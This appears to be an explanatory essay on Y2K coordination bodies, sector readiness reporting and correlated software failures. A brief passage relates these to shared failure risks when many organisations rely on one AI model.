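# Y2K coordination bodies, the mapping of dependencies between sectors, and correlated AI failures

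## The Year 2000 problem and the bodies set up to handle it

The Year 2000 (Y2K) problem was the risk that software storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and stop or give wrong results. Programmers had used the same two-digit format in bank mainframes, office computers and the chips inside lifts, factory machines and medical devices, in nearly every country. Between 1998 and 2000, governments set up temporary bodies to find out whether electricity, telecoms, finance and other sectors would keep working when the date changed, and to monitor the changeover. No serious disruption followed, and by the spring of 2000 the main bodies had closed or published their final reports.

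### The date fault

Programmers began dropping the "19" from years in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had been one of them. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K*, a lecture that draws on his years running the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, reports on Greenspan's 1998 testimony to Congress. Greenspan said he had been proud of the space he saved, and that it had not occurred to him that the programs would still be running decades later.

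Programmers kept using two-digit years even after memory became cheap. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes this mostly to compatibility, since new software had to exchange data with old software and few people wanted to do the extra work of supporting both date formats.

A program that keeps only the last two digits of each year calculates the age in 2000 of someone born in 1960 as 00 − 60 = −60, instead of 40. It might then halt, or it might carry −60 into the next calculation. Some programs lose the minus sign because of the way they store numbers, and then, in an example from FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, the answer comes out as 60. That may be the worst outcome, because 60 is a believable age and the error could easily go unnoticed.

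Sorting and comparing dates also go wrong, because 00 comes before 99. Thomas repeats a story that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. He also describes a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". Both mistakes happened years before 2000 because the fault can occur whenever a program handles a date across a century boundary, and many programs process future dates.

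A second, smaller problem was the leap day. Century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who knew only the four-year rule got this right by luck, but some who knew the century rule and forgot the 400-year exception got it wrong. The monitoring bodies therefore resumed their watch at the end of February.

*The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a Congressional Research Service briefing, explains why remediation (finding, repairing or replacing, and testing the faulty systems) was laborious even though correcting one date field is easy. Staff had to read through millions of lines of code, some of it in languages that few people still knew. Some organisations had lost the source code, the human-readable version of a program, which nobody can recover from the version the machine runs. Dozens of date standards were in use, so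 no single repair worked everywhere. After the repair, staff had to test each program alongside every other program it exchanged data with.

Many teams used windowing to avoid rewriting all their stored data. The programmer picks a pivot year, say 30, and the program treats 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s. This works until dates get near the pivot, or until two repaired systems with different pivots trade data. If one uses 30 and the other uses 50, the first reads "40" as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040, so they misread each other's dates even though each passes its own tests.

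The chips embedded in equipment caused the most uncertainty. Manufacturers had built them into industrial machinery, telephone networks, power grids and hospital devices, often with no record of whether a given chip handled dates. Estimates of how many would fail fell from 2 to 3% in late 1998 and early 1999 to 0.001% in tests from the last quarter of 1999, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The estimates fell this far only weeks before the deadline, which largely explains the alarm of the year before.

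### Why people feared that systems would fail together

Software had always had errors, but Thomas argues that this one could make a great many systems fail at the same time. This could happen in several ways.

A common-mode failure is many systems failing at about the same time because they share a fault or component. Thomas reports a case that Y2K coordinators collected. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got zero where it could only handle a positive number, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control and saved millions of dollars. The case also shows that a backup machine gives little protection against this sort of fault if it has the same design as the primary, because the same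 date will stop both.

In a cascading failure, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Electricity grids are the classic case. When a line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which also disconnect if this overloads them. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* reproduces the standard engineering definition, which describes this sequence of forced disconnections. Blackouts that spread this way in the United States in July and August 1996 cost an estimated $1.5 billion, according to the National Academies.

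Correlated failure is the broadest of these terms. It covers failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent, whatever the reason. Shared faults and cascades both produce correlated failures, but an experiment from the 1980s showed that failures can be correlated without either.

Engineers had proposed protecting critical software by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. If versions fail independently, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two given versions should fail on the same input once in a million, and three once in a billion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine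 whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would have had only about a one in 5,000 chance of producing an eight-way failure anywhere in the million tests.

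As far as anyone knows, the students hadn't copied from each other. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes in the same places, and when they asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were strikingly similar. The participants were students, some with little work experience, but Knight and Leveson cite an earlier survey that found common faults in about half of the European systems built this way for real use.

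Y2K raised fears of both common-mode and cascading failure. Common-mode failure was a risk because millions of systems shared a fault that would be triggered on the same night. Cascading failure was a risk because some sectors needed each other in order to work. Telephone exchanges need electricity, and power companies need telephones to run their networks efficiently. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, warned that a sustained failure of either could have cascading effects, and that most firms could do nothing about it themselves. Bad data could also spread, because a firm that had fully repaired its own database might still fill it with wrong dates from a supplier that hadn't.

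A shared date fault combined with cascading failures looks worse than either alone. An ordinary cascade starts in one place, and the neighbours can usually help, but a shared date fault might start several cascades on the same night and disable some of the backups too.

There were good reasons to doubt the worst versions of this. Brown and Campbell noted that Y2K, unlike an earthquake, came with years of warning, and that failures were already occurring gradually. By late 1999, surveys suggested that most firms had experienced some and had fixed them without much trouble. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) observed after the event that "failure" in equipment with embedded chips often meant a wrong date in a management record while the machine kept working. At the start of 1999, though, nobody could confirm any of this for a whole sector, let alone a country. The Senate committee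 had held ten hearings by that February and still told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January because "the data simply does not exist."

### The bodies and their dates

The US government was slow to react. In May 1997, by its own count, only 21% of the most important computer systems in its 24 major departments and agencies were ready. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

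- **April 1996.** A House of Representatives subcommittee on government management held the first congressional hearing on the Y2K problem, and that July it began grading federal agencies on their progress.
- **October 1997.** The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, a panel that President Clinton had appointed to study threats to essential networks such as power, telecoms and banking, delivered its report. Its main worry was attack, and in May 1998 Clinton followed it with a directive that gave the government five years to become able to protect those networks.
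- **February 1998.** Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (the President's Council), which coordinated the work of federal agencies and dealt with states, industry and other countries.
- **April 1998.** The Senate set up its Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (the Senate committee) to study how the date change would affect government and the private sector.
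- **February 1999.** The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) opened under United Nations auspices, with World Bank money, as a small body linking the national Y2K coordinators.
- **June 1999.** Clinton added the Information Coordination Center (ICC), which would collect status reports for the US government during the rollover, the change from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000 and the days around it.
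- **30 December 1999.** The ICC began round-the-clock monitoring, and it resumed on 28 February for the leap day.
- **29 February 2000.** The Senate committee published its final report and disbanded.
- **March 2000.** The IYCC had set 1 March as its closing date, and later that month the President's Council issued its own final report.

Other countries set up their own bodies. Britain had two, Thomas recalls. The Conservative government prompted the creation of Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to raise awareness among businesses. The Labour government that took office in 1997 wanted a body that was better funded and wholly government-backed, so it added Action 2000, which ran alongside Taskforce 2000.

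The first American hearing came 44 months before the deadline, but the ICC, the body that would monitor the rollover, had about six months to prepare.

### What it cost

The most familiar estimate of what Y2K cost the United States is about $100 billion. It comes from Brown and Campbell's Commerce Department study, which put the total "in the neighborhood of" that sum, or $365 per resident, with a peak of about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The estimate covers 1995 to 2001, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999), so it includes projected spending. It is also rounded, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives the department's total as $114 billion.

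The Senate committee adopted the $100 billion and put the federal share at $8.5 billion, though elsewhere in the same report it gives the White House budget office's figure of $8.34 billion. Other people got quite different totals:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (market research) | US | $134 billion |
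| Gartner Group (technology research) | US | $150–225 billion |
| IYCC | private sector, worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | worldwide | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | worldwide | $500 billion |
| Gartner Group, early forecast | worldwide | up to $600 billion |

There was no agreed way to count Y2K spending. One popular rule allowed a dollar for every line of code to check, repair and test. By early 1999, according to FindLaw, organisations had found more than 1.2 trillion lines to examine, which would have cost $1.2 trillion under that rule, twice Gartner's early forecast. But automated tools brought the cost down to a few pennies a line, according to the IYCC. Spending is also hard to count because, as Brown and Campbell point out, some of it bought new computers that firms would have bought a little later anyway. $100 billion therefore seems a reasonable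 order of magnitude for the United States, but the worldwide totals are much less certain.

Most of this money went on finding and fixing faults inside individual organisations. The coordinating bodies had the more unusual job of working out what would happen between organisations. The first question about them is whether their map of dependencies between sectors was good enough to have helped if things had gone badly.

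The second question is whether a body like the President's Council or the ICC could use the same method to find shared weaknesses in AI before they cause failures in many places at once. Many organisations can come to rely on one company's model, and nobody knows in advance when a fault will appear. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people using language models to write many versions of a program cheaply, which is a new form of the old experiment on independent programs. If one model writes them all, it's hard to see why their mistakes would be independent.

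## Choosing who coordinates and what powers they have

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, was responsible for the federal government's Y2K work until early 1998, and Sally Katzen supervised it alongside other duties. OMB could press agencies about their own computers, but nobody in the White House had the job of checking whether hospitals, telephone companies and power stations would be ready too. Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Clinton about this in November 1997. He suggested a Y2K "czar" to check on federal repairs and start a joint effort with industry, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which Bennett later chaired. In February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council, though its chair had much less power than "czar" suggests.

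### The order and the chair

Clinton set up the Council through Executive Order 13073, and an executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to the agencies that report to him. The wording, in the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), reflects that limit. Federal agencies had to "assure" that no critical federal program suffered a disruption. With the private operators of banks, telephone networks, transport and power stations, they only had to "cooperate". Clinton gave the chair four tasks:

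- overseeing agencies' work to keep their own systems running through 2000
- speaking for the executive branch on Y2K, at home and abroad
- coordinating policy with state, local and tribal governments
- promoting "appropriate Federal roles" in the private sector's work

Nobody defined an appropriate role for the chair, so he had to work one out with each industry. He could not order a private firm to repair anything or even to answer a question.

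The chair, John Koskinen, had been OMB's deputy director for management for three years, until July 1997. Clinton and Vice President Gore asked him to come back, as he recalled in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). He had few resources of his own, so it mattered that he held the rank of Assistant to the President and reported directly to Clinton. The order let him ask agencies for staff and information, and told their heads to supply both and to give Y2K their highest priority. Every quarter, he and the OMB director had to report to Clinton on the agencies' progress.

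Each executive department had one seat on the Council. The department's head had to fill it with someone authorized to commit the department's resources, so members could make agreements in meetings without going back for permission. Katzen became vice chair, which Koskinen said would provide continuity, according to Government Executive's *The Year 2000 Czar* (1998).

Koskinen expected to be a "coordinator, facilitator, and catalyst" with a fairly small staff, and he did not want to be a czar. He said the Council would reinforce the agencies' work without taking it over.

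### How the Council worked

The Council set up more than 25 working groups, each covering a sector of the economy or part of one. A federal agency that already dealt with the industry led each group, usually in partnership with a trade association. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council, the power industry's reliability body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, worked with the Securities Industry Association. By GAO's count, the groups formed partnerships with over 250 organisations. These partnerships spared the Council from building its own contacts in every industry. Trade associations could also reach thousands of firms that had never heard of the Council and had no reason to reply to it.

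Koskinen could be firmer with federal agencies. He attended monthly meetings with the senior managers of agencies that were falling behind. OMB had been collecting quarterly progress reports since May 1997, and it placed each of the 24 major departments and agencies in one of three tiers based on whether it thought the evidence supported the progress claimed.

The states ran many federal benefit programs but did not answer to Koskinen, so the Council needed a different approach with them. He had warned at the outset that data partners with unrepaired systems could undo an agency's own repairs. The Council therefore held monthly conference calls with state Y2K coordinators and met them at three summits it ran with the National Governors' Association.

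The Council had few powers itself, but it worked alongside bodies that controlled money, hiring and, in some industries, regulation. Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds in October 1998. OMB reviewed each agency's request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. Koskinen later said the funds were a great help in the last 15 months, because agencies could pay for problems they discovered late. The government's personnel office let agencies rehire retired staff for Y2K work without the usual cut in pay or military pension, and pay extra to programmers who might otherwise leave.

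### Congress and its auditors

Bennett had started with a Senate subcommittee on financial services. It could question bank regulators and held nine hearings on the financial industry's preparations, but it struggled to reach other industries. In April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee that could look at all industries.

The Senate committee could recommend laws but had no legislative authority, so Senate leaders chose members who also sat on committees such as Judiciary and Armed Services. With about 15 staff, the committee held 35 hearings, wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, and reprinted many of the letters in a public report. Two of its members' proposals became law. One protected firms that made honest statements about their readiness, and the other discouraged frivolous Y2K lawsuits.

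Publicity was the main tool of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In February 1999 its members told their Senate colleagues that they had made a difference by "holding individuals publicly accountable" for preparations. In its final report, the committee added that its letters had helped move responsibility in private firms from technical staff to top management, and called that move crucial to the outcome. This is plausible, since a chief executive who receives a letter from a senator will probably ask staff about the issue. But the committee was judging its own work and offered no measurement.

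In the House, Representative Stephen Horn's subcommittee on government management issued report cards that graded federal agencies. The Department of Energy told GAO that highly visible measures like the report cards got senior managers' attention and motivated them to perform. House and Senate committees held more than 100 Y2K hearings in four years.

GAO supplied much of the detail for the Council's design. It put Y2K on its list of high-risk problems in February 1997 and had issued over 160 reports and testimony statements by September 2000. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, published in April 1998, was the most important of these for the Council's design. In it, GAO asked Koskinen to assess the whole country's readiness sector by sector, including the risks from failures in critical infrastructure and from links abroad. GAO also asked for forums in which government and industry would assess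 readiness together and make sure that contingency plans existed.

The Council did both, though slowly. Koskinen told the working groups to begin assessing their sectors in October 1998, and the Council published its first summary on 7 January 1999, more than eight months after GAO's report and less than a year before the rollover. GAO's head, David Walker, testified two weeks later that the summary was a good step but that the country still lacked a comprehensive picture, partly because some industries had no data yet. It's hard to say how much of the sector structure was GAO's idea. GAO had sent Koskinen a draft by 18 March 1998, nine days into his job, but he may have been planning something similar.

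GAO also recommended that federal agencies write contingency plans for every critical process, have inspectors general or other outsiders check their progress, and identify the government's most important programs for special attention. It wanted more organisations to be required to report to OMB, which at the time asked 41 additional organisations for information but required regular reports from only nine.

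GAO recorded all of these recommendations as "implemented", sometimes generously. It closed its recommendation that agencies report their progress on systems meant to replace faulty ones, even though they still did not have to. It also closed its request for a personnel strategy, which Koskinen had never written, because it judged that the new hiring rules achieved the same purpose.

### From 21% to 99.9%

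OMB's main measure was the share of mission-critical systems, those an agency needs to do its main work, that were Y2K compliant. That share rose from 21% in May 1997 to 79% by February 1999, and to 93% in the next quarterly report. In November 1999, Koskinen said that fewer than ten systems remained, mostly in the Department of Defense, which had finished most of the repairs but still had to install them at bases and on ships (Route Fifty, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*, 1999). In mid-December, OMB put the share at 99.9% (Government Executive, *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000*, 1999).

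The agencies supplied these numbers themselves. OMB introduced its 93% figure with "Federal agencies report", and the Senate committee compared self-reporting in general to letting students grade their own tests.

Agencies also decided which of their systems were mission-critical. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell and one of the best-known pessimists about Y2K, warned in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) that managers under pressure could improve their figures by relabelling systems as noncritical. An agency with 100 critical systems, 70 of them ready, would report 70%. If it relabelled 20 of the unready ones, it would report 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, without repairing anything. Yardeni did not show that anyone had done this.

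Agencies had to have a plan for independent verification, and auditors inside the Department of Defense alone issued more than 200 reports on its Y2K work. But in November 1998 the agencies' own cost estimates added up to $7.2 billion, while OMB reported $6.4 billion and did not explain most of the differences.

The rollover itself is the best evidence that 99.9% was roughly right. GAO found that most of the errors federal agencies reported during it were minor and did not affect services. One of the serious errors hit a Defense Department system for processing intelligence satellite data, and the system was not fully working again until 3 January. Agencies chose which errors to report, but it would have been hard for them to hide a large failure in benefit payments or air traffic control.

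It is unclear how much of the improvement the Council caused. Some of it would have happened anyway as the deadline approached, and in the best-documented cases the push came from GAO or from an agency's own leaders. In January 1998 GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, had no central Y2K management and no complete list of its critical systems. The agency then created a strong program office, as GAO had recommended, and by September 1999 GAO was calling its progress excellent. The Defense Department dated its turning point to August 1998, when the Secretary of Defense told its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness. In both cases the work sped up after senior people took charge, which the Council was also trying to bring about through its monthly meetings.

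### Complaints and replies

Few people disputed that the government had started late. Koskinen started on 9 March 1998, less than 22 months before the rollover, and nine days later GAO testified that at the current pace agencies would not fix all their mission-critical systems in time. The Senate committee made the same forecast in February 1999, and it missed by only a handful of systems.

People disagreed more about whether the Council was too weak. Yardeni thought it might do more harm than good by giving the impression that the White House had the problem in hand. He wrote that Koskinen had no authority to act decisively and that each agency remained responsible for its own repairs. He pointed to Britain, where two cabinet committees were working on the problem and one was to commission a study of whether power and other utilities would fail. He wanted a second American council to assess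 the chance of failures in power, telecoms, banking, transport, health and government services, and to prepare national plans for them. Yardeni also put the odds of a severe global recession at 60%, a number he admitted had "nothing scientific" behind it.

His better argument was about dependencies. Each organisation was deciding which of its own systems to fix and which it might let fail. It could easily neglect a system that was unimportant to it but vital to a customer or supplier, and neither side would discover the problem until January 2000. A body that only added up each organisation's progress on its own critical systems would miss this.

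Koskinen's side could answer that OMB and the agencies already had a Y2K program, which the Council was "committed to enhance, not replace" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki). Industry seems to have liked this approach, judging by Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998). The Senate committee also concluded in 2000 that there had been too little time for regulation from above, except in industries that already had it, and that most information about a firm's readiness was out of date by the time anyone published it.

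But the critics were right about emergency planning for at least the Council's first year. In February 1999 the Senate committee reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had only draft plans and that there was no national strategy for keeping critical infrastructure running. It also wrote that "leadership at the highest levels is lacking", referring to company boards that treated Y2K as a technical matter and to parts of government without clear policies. GAO later called the Council's leadership "invaluable", but nothing large failed during the rollover, so it did not show how well the Council would have handled a major failure.

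### Persuasion, staff size and end dates

The Senate committee's 1999 survey of sectors offers some evidence on whether regulation would have worked better than persuasion. It found that heavily regulated businesses (banking, insurance and investment services) were furthest ahead, while health care, oil, education and farming lagged. Federal regulators had given satisfactory ratings to 95% of banks, thrifts and credit unions. Regulation probably helped, since examiners could inspect a bank's preparations. But banks also had a reason to care earlier, because a 30-year mortgage issued in 1970 ran to 2000.

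Compulsion worked less well when the regulator had to rely on what a firm chose to write. The SEC reminded public companies that its disclosure rules covered Y2K, but the statements it received in March 1998 were disappointing. Some companies told Bennett's staff off the record that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. Small chemical producers had no comparable regulator, and making new rules for them might have used up most of the remaining time. With a 22-month deadline, persuasion seems the right choice outside finance, but an earlier start would have left more options.

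Similar reasoning applied to the Council's small staff, which made the Council quick to set up and gave agencies little reason to see it as a rival. But the Council had to rely mostly on what agencies and trade associations told it. The staff was also too small for live monitoring, so the ICC needed roughly 175 to 200 people during the rollover.

Both main bodies were short-lived. According to The IT Law Wiki, the Council published its own account, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March 2000 and closed two days later. An end date probably made it easier to borrow good people and to win over departments that would have resisted a permanent overseer. But it also ended central leadership while related problems remained. GAO complained about this in September 2000, when audits were finding significant computer security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies.

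GAO proposed a permanent chief information officer for the whole federal government. Bennett agreed, but others at GAO's meeting on the lessons of Y2K disagreed or were unsure. OMB's director wanted to keep the role inside OMB. GAO doubted that OMB's officials had the time, since the office that would share the work was already handling 3,000 to 5,000 agency requests a year to collect information from the public.

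OMB also questioned how well the Y2K model would apply to other problems. It argued that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, which made it much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing and the government has to pay for long-term research. GAO accepted that Y2K was unique but still thought central leadership would help with the harder problems.

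## Getting firms to report how ready they were

Federal agencies had to send OMB progress figures every quarter, but power companies and hospitals did not have to report to the President's Council. The Council therefore asked trade associations to survey their members and pass on the totals. Many firms preferred not to answer, and the answers the associations received were hard to judge. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that self-reporting had produced unreliable assessments of most industries. It also complained that the results of many surveys had never reached the public, or even the committee.

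### Why firms kept quiet

Firms most often said they kept quiet about their readiness because they feared lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. Companies told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they might be sued if a statement about their readiness proved wrong, even if they had made it to help others with repairs. Some estimates put the total cost of Y2K litigation at $1 trillion, ten times the Commerce Department's estimate of what the problem would cost the whole country. The litigation estimates could not have been much better than guesses, but they gave lawyers a reason to tell clients to say as little as possible.

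A firm that admitted it was behind also risked losing customers to a rival that was just as far behind but said nothing. But if two companies owned the same controller, each had to test it from scratch unless one shared its results. The Senate committee thought that sharing data would speed up repairs and contingency planning, but found that firms were not doing it.

### What the 1998 Act protected

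Burton, in *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, traces the government's response to 27 July 1998, when Koskinen and Jacob Lew of OMB sent Congress a draft law. The result, U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), became law on 19 October. It covered "year 2000 statements", meaning almost any communication about whether a product, service or organisation could handle the date change. It gave extra protection to "readiness disclosures", which were written statements that a firm labelled as such and made about its own systems or products. The main protections were these:

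- Anyone suing over a false or misleading statement had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the firm had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless about whether it was true. An honest mistake was not enough.
- A plaintiff could not use a readiness disclosure against the firm that made it to prove that its contents were true. If a firm wrote that its billing system was not ready, a customer could not show a court that document to prove the system was not ready. Judges could lift this rule in cases of bad faith or fraud, and it did not fully cover claims that a firm had in effect announced it would break a contract.
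- A statement did not normally change a contract or a warranty.
- Until July 2001, competitors could work together on date failures without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise a boycott.
- A federal agency could designate a request for information as a "special year 2000 data gathering request". Unless the firm agreed, the agency could not pass the answers to third parties or release them under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit.

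The protection for special requests mattered most for the surveys because the agency could name a trade association or other private body to collect the answers.

The Act did not require anyone to make a statement, as FindLaw's *Year 2000* explained to companies. Customers could still sue over a Y2K failure itself, and regulators could still enforce their own rules. The Act also did not protect statements in SEC filings from lawsuits under the securities laws.

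An SEC rule required public companies to describe their Y2K position in their filings. The Senate committee's members had also introduced a bill, the CRASH Protection Act, to press the SEC for more meaningful disclosure to shareholders. In February 1999 the committee still found companies reluctant to report poor progress. Part of the reason may be that firms had the most legal protection when they answered confidential surveys and much less when they wrote to investors. Investors therefore probably learned less than the government did.

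### One utility's answer, from spreadsheet to White House

The chain of reports is easiest to follow in electricity. In May 1998 the Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) for a first assessment by September, and for assurance by July 1999 that power systems were ready. In June 1998 the department told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that it had no power to force the industry to comply. NERC was a voluntary body, founded in 1968 after a cascading blackout cut off power to almost 30 million people. It set the reliability standards for the grid, and its members came from every kind of utility.

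The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999) printed NERC's second report with the record of a hearing, and the report describes the process. Each month a utility filled in an Excel spreadsheet covering its project plans, power stations, substations, telecoms and business systems. For these it gave the percentage of work complete in three phases, along with the dates when it expected to finish:

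1. inventory, or listing everything that might contain the fault
2. assessment, or deciding which of those items were at risk
3. remediation and testing

NERC sent this questionnaire to the roughly 200 organisations that owned, operated or monitored the bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines. Trade associations surveyed about 3,000 local distributors, and the Nuclear Energy Institute covered the reactors.

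NERC then combined the answers, checked them and put the totals on its website. It named the organisations that had replied, but promised never to link them to their answers. Its staff questioned most of the utilities that expected to finish more than a month late. From early 1999 it planned to write to the chief executive of any utility whose program fell short, for example by missing two monthly reports in a row or having no written plan. NERC had no legal power over these firms, so this was about as much pressure as it could apply.

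The results went every quarter to the Department of Energy, which led the electric power working group of the President's Council. The Council used them in the four public summaries of sector readiness it issued in 1999. The first, issued on 7 January, described how the working groups were organised. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought it contained little quantitative information. NERC published its second report, with much better numbers, on 11 January.

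That month GAO suggested that the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion report how many firms each survey had approached and how many had replied. It also wanted the associations to name the firms that replied, and raised the possibility of legally requiring disclosure if voluntary surveys failed. Koskinen answered that some associations were already naming participants and that more firms had taken part as a result. The second summary, on 21 April, gave these details "to the extent possible" and broke some sectors into their main parts. In the headline of its announcement, the Council said that key sectors were making progress but substantial work remained. Later summaries filled gaps that GAO had complained about, including railways and health care.

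### The numbers

NERC's surveys of the bulk power system show steady progress:

| Date of survey | Organisations answering | Inventory done | Assessment done | Remediation and testing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 144 of about 200 | 87% | 65% | 28% |
| October 1998 | 188 of about 200 | not given | 75% | 36% |
| November 1998 | 194 of 198 | 96% | 82% | 44% |
| March 1999 | not given | not given | not given | over 75% |

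The March figure comes from IndustryWeek's *Electric Utility Industry Ready For 2000, Says Y2K Report*. More than 99% of the critical parts of the American and Canadian systems were ready by 3 August 1999, according to NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999).

NERC credited the jump in responses partly to the Disclosure Act and partly to the credibility of its own first report. The timing fits both explanations, since the biggest rise, from 155 organisations in September to 188 in October, came a few weeks after the report and coincided with the signing of the Act. An executive of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, testified in February 1999 that the Act's provision on data gathering had been particularly helpful, but that fear of liability was still discouraging some Y2K work.

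For telecoms, the Senate committee reported in February 1999 that the industry had tested more than 80% of public network systems and considered them compliant. It expected 99% of access lines, the connections to customers, to be compliant by the autumn. On 30 March the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, called itself "guardedly optimistic", according to Nunno. By November Koskinen was saying that the carriers serving over 90% of the public were all ready. These figures do not form a trend because they measure different things: systems, lines and carriers.

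The banking figures also measure different things. By February, examiners had rated 95% of institutions satisfactory, presumably for their progress, while Koskinen said in November that 99.6% of banks were "ready".

### How a readiness figure could mislead

NERC reported that about 98% of North American electricity organisations had taken part in its assessment by November 1998, including 2,821 of 2,888 local distributors. But GAO, reviewing data from the same quarter, found that about 73% of municipal distributors and 23% of cooperatives had not reported their status. Both counts can be right if a utility could take part without saying how ready it was. In electricity, the Senate committee worried most about firms like these, roughly 1,000 small rural utilities that might not have the money for repairs.

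Less information was available about other sectors. In January 1998 a federal group wrote to more than 16,000 manufacturers of medical and scientific products. Over 1,900 of them made equipment with computer components, and many of those still had not supplied information by April 1999, Nunno reported. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, told Congress that it knew too little about small and mid-sized chemical firms to draw detailed conclusions. Unprepared firms probably had the least incentive to reply, so an average of the replies is likely to overstate how ready the sector was.

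Even firms that replied in full did not all measure readiness the same way. NERC deliberately avoided strict definitions of its three phases, so that they would not clash with the terms utilities used in their own projects. It defined "Y2K Ready" as suitable for continued use into 2000, a weaker standard than "Y2K Compliant", which meant handling every date correctly. A controller that logged the wrong year but kept the generator running would count as ready. That was a sensible test for maintaining the power supply, but a system could pass it and still send bad dates to another organization's systems.

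Some utilities misread the form in ways that made them look less ready than they were. One had a written plan that filled a two-inch binder and that staff used every day, but reported it as "in progress" because they kept updating it. Others counted systems unrelated to supplying power, or assumed they could not call themselves ready until 31 December.

Readers made mistakes too. The Senate committee, citing NERC, wrote that only about half of utilities had completed remediation by December 1998. It may have misread a figure about components. When NERC published its second report in January, the Department of Energy said that utilities had tested more than half of their mission-critical components by the end of December, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1999). That figure measures progress across utilities, not how many had finished, and as of November only a few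 small utilities had completed the work.

GAO and NERC also disagreed about the results of the same November survey. NERC wrote that more than two thirds of the organisations intended to meet the industry's target of being ready by 30 June 1999, while GAO counted 46% that expected to miss it. NERC may have discounted some late dates after talking to the utilities concerned, but the gap is large for a yes-or-no question.

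Published figures were usually out of date. GAO's report on electricity came out on 6 April 1999 and used the November average of 44% for remediation and testing. NERC's figure for the end of March was over 75%, so GAO's report made the industry look much further behind than it was.

Secrecy was harder to fix, because firms had answered on a promise of confidentiality, which limited how their answers could be used. A hospital could learn that the average utility was 44% done but could not look up its own utility's progress. In February 1999 GAO suggested that the Department of Energy encourage state regulators to require full public disclosure from each organisation transmitting or distributing power, including its expected date of readiness and its worst-case scenario. A department official agreed in general and said the department would raise the issue with the states. NERC's August report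 named 251 organisations that met its criteria, but the list combined those that were ready with those that were ready "With Limited Exceptions". Customers of a utility missing from the list still had to ask the utility directly.

### Examiners, inspectors and traffic lights

Examiners rated banks' Y2K preparations, so banks could not simply stay silent or grade themselves. Nunno notes that Congress passed a law in 1998 enabling all the financial regulators to examine the Y2K work of the institutions they oversaw. These examinations make the banking numbers more trustworthy than most, but they required a large, permanent staff of examiners that few other industries had.

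Nuclear power had both self-reports and outside inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every operating plant to report its status by 1 July 1999. It also audited 12 plants in detail, and its inspectors later reviewed all 103 reactors on site. The NRC found no Y2K problem affecting the systems needed to shut a plant down safely. This broadly matched what the industry had said about safety, which is some evidence that its self-reports were honest. But the NRC's legal authority covered safety, so its inspections were a weaker check on whether a plant would keep producing electricity.

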